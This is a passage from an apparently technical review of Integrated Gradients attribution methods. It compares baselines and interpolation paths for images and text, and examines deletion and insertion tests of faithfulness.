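Averaging can also make a map look better for reasons that have little to do with the model. With Gaussian noise as the baseline, expected gradients closely resembles SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. One version of SmoothGrad multiplies each gradient by the noisy image, whereas expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone. SmoothGrad also takes gradients only at the noisy copies, not at points between them and the input. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest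 that both methods produce smooth maps because they add noise to each pixel independently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and independent noise makes them less similar, so the network can't rely on one pixel for information about its neighbours. If they are right, some of the smoothness comes from assuming that absent pixels vary independently, which is false for photographs.

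### How much the choice matters in practice

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a standard classifier, ResNet18. It tests IG and two variants that replace IG's straight line with other paths. The results are measured with DiffID, which is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test, so higher is better. The insertion test adds pixels in order of their attribution scores and tracks how quickly the model's confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and tracks how quickly confidence falls.

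| Method | Zero baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Switching from the zero baseline to the blurred one nearly doubled IG's score. The best baseline was different for each method, so a ranking of baselines for one path may not hold for another. The choice of baseline also affects how much a new path appears to improve on IG. With zero baselines, Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189. If IG uses a blurred baseline, the lead shrinks to 0.042, so a better baseline would have given IG more than three quarters of the improvement. Kim and colleagues used a zero baseline for IG in their main comparison, as is common practice.

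Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets of motion sensor readings, credit card fraud, crime rates, spam and criminal reoffending. They replaced the highest-scored features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. For IG, they used a network with one hidden layer. No baseline was best in every case. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines generally did well, while uniform noise and maximum distance often did little or no better than random scores.

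Uniform noise performed poorly, although it had been one of the better baselines in Sturmfels and colleagues' tests on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. Uniform noise can combine column values that never occur together in a real record, and the maximum distance baseline may be an outlier.

The good result for constant baselines supports using zero less than it appears to, because Haug and colleagues had rescaled the continuous columns to have a mean of 0. A vector of zeros therefore stood for the average record. With raw ages, incomes or blood sugar readings, it would be a very different baseline.

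These tests can provide stronger evidence that the baseline matters than that any particular baseline is best. They have to replace removed features with something, and that choice can favour a baseline of the same kind. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, found that the blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them.

### Baselines for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. The oldest choice is an embedding of all zeros, which matches no real token. Sundararajan and colleagues defended it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit a word of no importance would have an embedding of zero. A second choice is the padding token, which software adds to make the texts in a batch the same length. A third is the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word.

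Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argued for the mask token as the baseline because the model is trained to treat it as a missing word, so it should lie about equally far from all words. The padding token gets no such training and could by chance lie close to a meaningful word. Switching IG from padding to mask improved the results for all nine combinations of three BERT-like models and three sets of film reviews. With DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, masking the top 20% of words lowered the prediction by 0.534 with the mask baseline and by 0.186 with the padding baseline. The difference is large, but the test itself masks words, which may favour the mask baseline.

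*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the mask and padding tokens by how close the model's output was to zero for each. For sequences of 25 to 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for all masks and between 0.69 and 1.12 for all padding. For a single token, the two were about equal, at 1.36 and 1.40, so the mask is a neutral baseline only for longer texts. The paper suggests that padding does worse because training has changed its embedding, whereas Enguehard objected to padding because training leaves its embedding unchanged. They agree on the mask token, but their explanations for why padding fails can't both be right for the same model.

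Stronger evidence comes from models whose important words are known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted special tokens into training texts so that the tokens determined the label. Models trained on these texts were almost always right on test texts with these tokens, while models trained without the tokens did no better than chance, which confirms that the tokens drove the predictions. The table gives the share of texts in which IG ranked the token first for a BERT model, for the simplest shortcut, a single token.

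| Baseline | Short film reviews (SST2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Bastings and colleagues also tried two kinds of shortcut that involved a pair of tokens. The mask token was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset. It was still far from reliable, and it lost much of its advantage when they explained the model's probability instead of the logit, the raw score behind that probability. For toxic comments, the share fell from 0.69 to 0.27. A simpler method, the L2 norm of the plain gradient, found the single shortcut token in 99% of cases in all three datasets. The results come from one training run per model. For the LSTM, an older type of network, the zero embedding often matched or beat the alternatives.

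Most current chatbots are autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this leaves IG without a suitable baseline for them, because they were never trained to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. The paper's own model was trained to fill in masks, so it uses the mask embedding as the baseline. That training is a good reason to choose the mask embedding as an endpoint, but it doesn't justify the rest of the path, because it never included embeddings partway between a mask and a word.

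For a model without a mask token, we can use an ordinary neutral text as the baseline, such as "The film was average" for "The film was superb", so that both ends of the path are normal inputs. But IG subtracts embeddings position by position, so the two texts must have the same number of tokens, and matching words should be in the same positions. The shared words then score exactly 0 and "superb" receives all the attribution, even if its effect depends on "film". This is the same blindness to the baseline that we saw with colours. A neutral text with no words in common avoids this problem, but the comparison then includes every other difference between the two texts.

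Baselines also differ in how much of the text is absent at once. Standard IG starts from a text of only baseline tokens. Enguehard instead gives each word its own baseline, the original sentence with only that word masked, and computes a separate path for it. This made the choice of token matter much less on most of the tests. For DistilBERT on SST2, masking the top words lowered the prediction by 0.473 with the mask baseline and 0.466 with padding, compared with 0.445 and 0.251 for standard IG. The method needs a set of gradients for each word, and it loses completeness for the sentence as a whole. The scores for one word's embedding add up to the effect of replacing that word, but those effects don't generally add up to the effect of replacing all the words at once.

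### The baseline as a question

The best defence of IG is that choosing a baseline lets the user specify which comparison to explain. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as a possible advantage of methods with an explicit baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe conflicting scores from two baselines as valid answers to different comparison questions. On this view, the two-pixel model's attributions don't contradict each other. The output is higher than for a black image because the first pixel is brighter, and higher than for a white image because the second pixel is darker. Both explanations are correct, and neither pixel has a true share of the output that is independent of the comparison.

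This is right, but it settles only the cases where the user has a comparison in mind. A forecaster may want to know why today's prediction differs from the usual one for this date, from a reference forecast, or from another run of the same model with slightly different starting conditions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* lists these as possible baselines, because a weather system has no natural "off" state.

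The defence is weaker for baselines that no one would choose as a comparison. Few people want to know why a model scores a review as more positive than a row of zero embeddings. Even a sensible-sounding comparison can involve an impossible case. The average state of a weather system may never occur, and a model's output for it may then mean little. In Sarpong and Commey's example of $F = x_1x_2$, a baseline of (1, 0) is used to measure the effect of changing $x_2$ alone. If the two features always have equal values in the data, the model was never trained on an input like (1, 0).

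A reader also needs to know the baseline to interpret IG scores, and a heat map doesn't show it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied IG to a small model of a chaotic system, with the mean state as the baseline, and all the variables had low scores near the centre of the system's range. A reader who didn't know the baseline could conclude that the variables don't matter there, when in fact the inputs were close to the baseline. When scores go straight into a training process, no reader is there to allow for this, and the choice of baseline determines what the process counts as a contribution.

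Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, turn the defence into a rule. A user may choose any input as the baseline, but must present the scores as explaining the difference between two outputs by the difference between two inputs. They reject the near-zero rule because it can't be applied to many models. For example, DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures, outputs box coordinates as well as class scores. Even for an entirely black image, it outputs boxes with nonzero coordinates.

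The rule clearly improves how scores are reported, but it gives little help in choosing a baseline. Cui and Fan recommend an image of zeros for explaining a picture by itself, because both people and models supposedly read pixel values relative to zero. Kindermans and colleagues' shifted digits are a counterexample, since a network can compute the same function with black encoded as 0 or as −1. Cui and Fan also propose judging explanations by the completeness gap, but in the two-pixel model that gap is zero whether the baseline is black, white or grey.

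Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, try to define absence by the model's output instead of choosing a baseline input. Following Tan and co-workers, they take "no information" to mean a prediction that gives every class the same probability, such as 0.1% each for 1,000 classes. Their method starts at the photograph and changes it in small steps, so that the model's prediction moves towards this even distribution along the shortest route in a standard geometry of probabilities. The image it reaches is the baseline, and the method adds up the gradients along the sequence of images.

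This replaces an arbitrary colour with a definition that applies to any classifier. But many inputs can produce the same undecided output, as black, white and grey do in the two-pixel model. Which one becomes the baseline depends on the search, which starts from the photograph and limits the size of each step. The resulting image may still contain much of the original object, changed just enough to make the output undecided. This resembles the altered microscope that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. Martino and Tschiatschek reduce the risk by penalising changes that are not spatially smooth.

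In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, one measure of map quality, and was only competitive on the others. Instead of an even distribution, its target can also be a prediction that favours another class or splits the probability equally between two classes. This lets a user ask why the model chose "goldfinch" over a particular alternative, which they can't do by choosing a background colour.

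## The path between baseline and input

Even with a fixed baseline, attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and how this rise is divided between $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on the path.

| Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1 | 0 |
| Raise $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
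| Raise $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley values) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output. If $x_1$ rises first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise, and $x_2$ gets the credit. If $x_2$ rises first, $x_1$ gets the credit. Every row sums to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG with Shapley values on this function and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

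At (1, 3), a small change in $x_2$ has no effect, which is a reason to give $x_1$ all the credit, but neither feature produces any output without the other, which is a reason to split the credit evenly. IG's scores are also less stable than Shapley values. IG gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), while Shapley values split the credit equally at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues show that for networks with ReLUs or maxima, there may be no limit on how fast IG's scores change with the input.

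### When the path matters

The path doesn't affect the scores if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$. The slope in each feature then depends only on that feature's value, so the feature's score is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ along any path.

When features interact, the slope with respect to one depends on the values of the others, and therefore on how far the others have already moved. For a smooth function of two features, the gap between $x_1$'s scores on two paths is the integral of $\partial^2 F/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$ over the area between them. For $x_1x_2$ this derivative is 1 everywhere, so the gap equals the area. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), $x_1$ scores 0.5 on the straight line and 1 on the path where $x_2$ rises to 1 before $x_1$ changes, and the area between those paths is 0.5.

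*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG and Shapley values agree for additive models and for products of different features. For $x_1x_2$, changing the features one at a time gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on the order, and these average to the (0.5, 0.5) that IG gives along the straight line. The methods disagree on $x_1x_2^2$, where Shapley values still split the output evenly but IG gives a third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$.

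Feng and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated records. Even when the true function was additive, IG and Shapley values disagreed slightly about the trained network, because it only approximated that function. The disagreements were modest overall, so the researchers treat the choice between the methods as one of convenience. They recommend Shapley values because IG can't be used on decision trees, which have no useful gradients. IG is more convenient for images. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so following a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network, compared with 20 to 300 for IG.

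The usual argument for choosing the straight line over other single paths is that it satisfies the symmetry axiom, but some curved paths do too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give one in which a feature that has to travel a distance $d$ has covered a fraction $t^{d^2}$ of it at time $t$. For the function $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline and input (1, 0.5), this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while IG gives 0.25 to each feature.

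### Inputs unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues also objected that computing Shapley values involves changing features one at a time, which produces mixtures of baseline and input that may be very different from anything seen in training. This could distort the scores.

The same objection applies to the straight line. With a black baseline, IG takes gradients at photographs dimmed to a few per cent of their brightness. With text, it takes them at embeddings between a mask token and a word, which correspond to no token. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain the gradients in such regions, where the model is extrapolating. These gradients are still correct slopes of the function, but they may reveal little about how the model responds to real inputs.

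How much this matters depends on where along the path the model's output changes. By completeness, the attributions from any stretch of the path sum to the change in output over that stretch, so plotting the output along the path shows which intermediate inputs account for the total attribution.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar plot for a photograph with a black baseline. Nearly all of the change in output, and therefore nearly all of the total attribution, came before $\alpha = 0.3$, when the image was at less than a third of its full brightness.

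The rest of the path still affected the map, because the gradients remained large after $\alpha = 0.3$ even though the output hardly changed. Suppose two pixels brighten at the same rate, one with a gradient of 5 and the other with a gradient of −5. The output stays the same, but one pixel's score keeps rising and the other's keeps falling. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so these contributions build up in individual pixels instead of averaging out. They say this causes much of the speckle on irrelevant parts of IG maps. Taking more steps wouldn't remove it, because it is also present in the exact integral.

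### Guided IG

Guided IG uses the model's gradients to determine the path. At each step, it moves only some of the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients, towards the photograph. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have fallen.

This path can stray far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested versions that must return to it at evenly spaced anchor points. The table shows how well each map, including one from an edge detector that does not use the model, picked out the regions people had marked in the images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

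| Method (black baseline) | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did better than IG on ordinary photographs but worse than the edge detector on retinal images. With twenty anchors, it no longer did worse than the edge detector on retinal images, though it did slightly less well on the photographs than before.

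A second measure tracks how quickly the model's confidence recovers as the image is revealed, starting with the highest-scored regions. On ImageNet with Inception, IG scored 0.499, while Guided IG scored 0.516 without anchors and 0.546 with 20. On Open Images, Guided IG scored 0.634 without anchors, worse than IG's 0.694, and 0.701 with 20. The anchored version is therefore better supported, and it is also closer to IG.

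### Blurring instead of dimming

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace dimming with blurring. Their path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. If $L_\alpha$ is the image blurred with variance $\alpha$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{BlurIG} = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L_\alpha}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

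The aim is to avoid intermediate images with features absent from the photograph. Blending a photograph with random noise can create new bright and dark spots, and the network may respond to those. Gaussian blur can't create such spots, because local peaks of brightness never rise and local dips never fall as the blur increases. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that Gaussian blur is the only blur with this property, under conditions such as treating all directions and scales alike.

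They tested whether this makes the path more natural by recording the last wrong label the model gave before settling on the right one. In a standard hierarchy of concepts, that label was on average 8.59 steps from the correct one for the blur path and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline, which is a small difference. For lemons, the most frequent last wrong label was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the IG path.

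Agreement with human-drawn boxes on ImageNet also improved only slightly, from 0.710 for IG with a black baseline to 0.738. Averaging IG over a black and a white baseline gave 0.729, so much of the gain did not require a new path. On retinal images, the scores were 0.831 for Blur IG and 0.828 for IG.

The blur path reveals more about the level of detail a model uses. Most of the score for "steel arch bridge" accumulated while the image was still quite blurred, with the blur's standard deviation between 6 and 3. For "Maltese dog" it accumulated between 3 and 0, which suggests the model needed fine detail to identify the breed. In a violin recording, high frequencies counted towards the label "violin" but against "music", and low frequencies did the opposite.

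Xu and colleagues' method fixes the type of baseline, although they say it needs none. The scores still account for the difference from the most blurred image, and the user has to decide how blurred that image is.

### Paths for text

Blurring has no obvious equivalent for text, where the problem is that points between embeddings are not words. Discretized IG, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, keeps the intermediate points close to real words. From the current point, it finds a nearby word in the vocabulary, adjusts any coordinate of that word's embedding that would move away from the baseline, and uses the result as the next point. The adjustment keeps every coordinate moving in one direction, but it also moves the point off the real word's embedding.

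Enguehard's Sequential IG gives each word its own path and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The model therefore never processes a whole sentence of interpolated embeddings, although the embedding of the word being scored is still interpolated.

### Two methods from 2026

Spectral IG, from Kim and colleagues, adds coarse structure before fine detail, as Blur IG does, but works from any baseline. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and the baseline into layers, ordered by how much of the difference each accounts for. With the recommended setting, the strongest layer fades in over the first 40% of the path, a layer half as strong fades in between 30% and 70%, and the weakest layers fade in over the last 40%. If all layers fade in together over the whole path, the result is IG.

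Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on three image datasets with three networks each. Spectral IG had the best DiffID score (insertion minus deletion) in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.342, and the next best method, Blur IG, scored 0.312. Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG.

After any number of layers, the partial image is the closest possible approximation to the full difference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make the scores faithful. They also tried the method on text, where it came close to IG's results only when the layers overlapped so much that the path was nearly straight.

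FRInGe, from Martino and Tschiatschek, bases its path on the model's predictions, which move towards an even distribution over the classes. It takes the square roots of the class probabilities, which places every prediction on a sphere because the squares of the roots sum to 1. The shortest route from the input's prediction to the even distribution is then an arc, and FRInGe marks waypoints along it. At each waypoint, it solves for a small change to the image that moves the prediction towards the next one. FRInGe-B, a version that needs less computation, tracks only the probability of the predicted class against all others combined.

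| Measure, ResNet-18 | IG | Blur IG | FRInGe | FRInGe-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude Aligned Scoring, insertion (higher is better) | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.601 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.415 | 0.563 | 0.492 | 0.541 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.095 |

Magnitude Aligned Scoring considers the sizes of the scores as well as their order. On the insertion version of this metric, FRInGe beat all ten competing methods for five of six networks. Blur IG was the best competing method on plain insertion and deletion, perhaps because these tests also remove pixels by blurring. FRInGe-B beat the full FRInGe on both plain tests for five networks, so keeping track of every class didn't help on those tests.

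### What the other paths give up

All of these methods except Sequential IG keep completeness in some form, but each lacks at least one other property of IG. In the table, positivity means that no score is negative if the output never falls as features move towards their input values.

| Method | What determines the path | Main properties lost |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Baseline, input and the model's slopes | Linearity, affine scale invariance |
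| Blur IG | Input | Symmetry, positivity |
| Discretized IG | Baseline, input and vocabulary | Symmetry |
| Sequential IG | One word at a time | Completeness for the whole sentence |
| Spectral IG | Baseline and input | Symmetry, positivity |
| FRInGe | Input and the model's predictions | Linearity, symmetry, positivity |

Losing linearity matters most to anyone who compares scores between models. For $F = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the slopes at the baseline are 1 and 0, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first, which has no effect on the output. It then moves $x_1$, which scores 2. Adding $2x_2$ to the function changes the slopes at the baseline to 1 and 2, so $x_1$ moves first and scores only 1. Its score has halved, although the new term doesn't involve $x_1$. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 in both cases. A training process that monitored Guided IG scores could therefore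 record a drop in a feature's contribution when the feature's effect on the output hadn't changed.

Guided IG's scores also depend on the units of the features. In the second function, expressing $x_1$ in a unit four times as large raises its slope from 1 to 4. Guided IG then moves $x_2$ first, and the scores change from (1, 3) to (2, 2). This matters more for tables, whose columns usually have different units, than for images, whose pixels all share one.

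Sarpong and Commey also say that Guided IG loses symmetry, but they describe the method as following the steepest slopes, the reverse of its actual rule. The appendix to *Guided Integrated Gradients* proves that the method preserves symmetry. If two features play the same role and have equal values, their slopes are equal, so they move together.

Spectral IG does not satisfy the original symmetry axiom. Consider a square image of four pixels, all white (1) except for a black one (0) at the bottom right, with a black baseline. At 40% of the path, the top-left pixel has a value of 1.16, the top-right 0.74 and the bottom-right 0.41. If the model multiplies the two top pixels, they play the same role and have the same values in both the baseline and the image, but their scores are 0.28 and 0.72. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry. If rotating or reflecting an image never changes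 the model's output, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the image.

The bottom-right pixel also shows how positivity fails. It is black at both ends of the path but turns grey along the way. If the model multiplies the two right-hand pixels, the output is 0 at both ends, but the top pixel scores 0.22 and the bottom one −0.22. IG gives both a score of 0. Blurring can also make a pixel brighter and then darker again. Xu and colleagues defend giving up symmetry because symmetry ignores where pixels are, which matters in a picture.

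FRInGe's completeness is also limited because its path may stop before the prediction is fully even. The scores then account for the difference from the image where the path stopped.

### Whether a cleaner map is a better one

Every path is complete if the integral is accurate, so researchers could try paths until a map looked right, and completeness would never rule one out. With Guided IG, cleanness is the explicit goal. Ideally, its path would minimise

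$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha ,$$

the total size of all contributions along the path. The rule of moving the flattest pixels first is a cheap approximation. A path that makes this quantity small will produce a clean map whether it has avoided noise or real use of the background. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, Guided IG gives $x_2$ a score of 0, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would halve the output.

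Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that Guided IG's path avoids noise. They are right that the straight line has a problem, because scores that build up while the output is flat are hard to defend as contributions to the output. To measure the noise, they followed random loops that started and ended at the same photograph. They took every pixel's true score to be zero, because a loop's scores cancel out when averaged with those of its reverse. On Inception, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of IG's.

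This test favours Guided IG, however, because when the right answer is zero, any method that produces smaller scores has a smaller error. Interactions between pixels also produce nonzero scores around a loop, even without noise. The retinal images are a more demanding test because small lesions matter there, and the version without anchors lost much of the signal along with the noise.

Similar doubts apply to FRInGe. It did worse on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and the insertion test without its smoothness penalties, so part of its advantage comes from assuming that images should change smoothly, not from the geometry of the model's predictions. Martino and Tschiatschek also tuned its settings on insertion, deletion and infidelity, three of the measures used in the comparison, though not on Magnitude Aligned Scoring.

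Paths that don't depend on the model, such as those of Blur IG and Spectral IG, are less open to this objection because they can't adapt to hide what a particular model does. Their designers could still have chosen them because they produce attractive maps, and whether the metrics used to rank them are sound is a separate question. The evidence supports the claim that the straight line adds noise, but it doesn't show that everything another path removes is noise.

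Testing what two maps imply about the model is a more convincing way to choose between them. Xu and colleagues did this with a photograph of a container that the network correctly classified as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG and Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarser maps, highlighted the top of the container. They then found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour but with no packaging label as "water jug".

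## Faithfulness and the tests that measure it

Researchers use insertion and deletion scores to rank baselines and paths because they assume those scores measure faithfulness. The usual definition, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* traces to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is that a faithful explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. This definition doesn't include a procedure for checking whether an explanation is faithful.

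*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* replaces it with two conditions that someone can check. The first, agreement, concerns interventions such as replacing a word with a mask token. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in the output when we carry out the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the change that the scores alone imply. For every intervention in a chosen family, agreement requires

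$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

In the earlier example of $F = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), IG gives each feature 0.5. Setting both features to 0 lowers the output by 1, which matches the sum of their scores, but setting only one to 0 also lowers it by 1, which is 0.5 more than that feature's score. IG is therefore faithful with zero tolerance if the only intervention is a full reset to the baseline, but the tolerance must be at least 0.5 if the family includes single resets. Completeness means that the scores match the change in output for the full reset, so Cui and Fan's proposal to judge explanations by the completeness gap covers only that intervention.

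The same paper lists IG among the gradient methods that fail agreement because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes. This criticism is fair for single features, as the product example shows, but not for IG's scores taken together, which add up to the effect of a very large change.

Validity is harder to satisfy with existing models. The paper's own model was trained to fill in masked text, but an ordinary image classifier is trained on few photographs with blacked-out regions. The definition is still an improvement for other models, because it requires anyone who calls a map faithful to name the model, the interventions and the tolerance.

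### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose a hospital's records give each patient's temperature in two columns, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and a network uses only the Celsius column. A faithful attribution, meaning one that is true to the model, gives Fahrenheit a score of 0, as IG does because it satisfies the dummy axiom. An attribution that is true to the data treats the columns alike because they carry the same information. A researcher looking for symptoms that predict a disease may want the attribution that is true to the data, but an auditor who wants to know what happens if the Celsius thermometer breaks needs the faithful one.

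Agreement with human judgement does not measure faithfulness. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, point out that using it as a test assumes that people look at the best features and that the model has learned to use them. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, found almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) between faithfulness and agreement with human rationales in three models.

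### Deletion and insertion

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the result of a deletion test as

$$\mathrm{Deletion}(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big).$$

Here $u$ lists the $d$ features from highest score to lowest, and $\Pi$ sets the first $i$ of them to a replacement value. A low total means the output fell early. An insertion test starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores the real values in the same order, so a high total is better.

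Similar tests exist for text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses comprehensiveness, which is how much the output falls when we remove the top tokens, and sufficiency, which is how much it falls when we keep only those tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies deletion tests to attributions traced through a model's written reasoning.

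All these tests use only the order of the scores, so scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) get the same result, although they describe very different models. Infidelity, another measure in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also uses their sizes and comes closest to checking agreement. It alters the input at random many times, compares each change in output with the change the scores imply, and averages the squared errors. For $x_1x_2$, the errors are 0.5 for resetting either feature and 0 for resetting both, so the average squared error over those three cases is about 0.17.

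*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested several baselines for IG on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the pixels with the highest attributions with the mean colour or a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from training samples or uniform noise beat most of the others. A second test replaced a box around each map's centre of mass. In that test, every baseline did about equally well and only slightly better than a map of random noise, likely because photographers put objects in the middle, where a noise map's centre of mass also falls.

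A large fall in the output after pixels are removed may only mean that the altered image is unlike the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. A small fall may not mean that the removed input was unimportant, because neighbouring pixels reveal much about a missing one, and language models can replace missing text from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that several attribution methods had selected as the sources of a model's biographical text. The effect was limited for every method, because models can write plausible biographies without the source.

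Interactions between features cause a third problem. Cui and Fan give the example of a couple with a child. A removal test credits the child entirely to the father, because there would be no child without him, and entirely to the mother for the same reason. In the product $x_1x_2$, the deletion score is the same whichever feature is removed first.

A good deletion score supports only the claim that replacing features in order of attribution, with the chosen replacement value, lowers this model's output faster than the other orders tested.

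### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues measured how much of a deletion result comes from the replacement value. They computed maps with more than 15 attribution methods for over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard classifier, ResNet50. They then repeated the test with different replacements from a set of eleven:

- black, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset;
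- the photograph's own mean colour;
- uniform or Gaussian noise;
- pixels shuffled across the whole photograph or within a small area;
- a version of the photograph with the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled.

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

Rankings under insertion were much more stable for ResNet50, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image with none of the photograph in it, so it favors the map that brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score accumulated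 while they were still fairly close. With a vision transformer, a different kind of classifier, even the insertion rankings shifted somewhat.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get stable rankings. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten replacement values and twelve methods, and the rankings still depended on the replacement value. Kim and colleagues' DiffID also subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so Spectral IG's lead over other paths could change with a different replacement value.

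The instability appears even in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Replacing feature $i$ with 0 lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, so the best removal order runs from the largest $w_ix_i$ to the smallest. IG with a zero baseline and gradient times input both give exactly these scores. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the expected change is $0.5w_i$, so the best order depends only on the weights.

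Picard and colleagues' proof that the plain gradient is optimal in the noise case has the order backwards. The noise raises features on average, so the output stays lowest when the features with the smallest weights change first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. Their main conclusion still holds, because no single order is best for both replacements.

### A replacement value for each model

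Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing images far from the training data. None of the eleven they tested did both, and the ones that removed more information generally produced images further from that data. Several weren't blank inputs to the network, because ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence when given an image made only of the replacement.

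Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model has a different flaw. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but when the test removes it, the generative model fills in more snow. The classifier's output barely falls, so the faithful map scores poorly.

Their remedy is to compute an image that contains as little information as possible for the particular network:

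$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|_2^2 .$$

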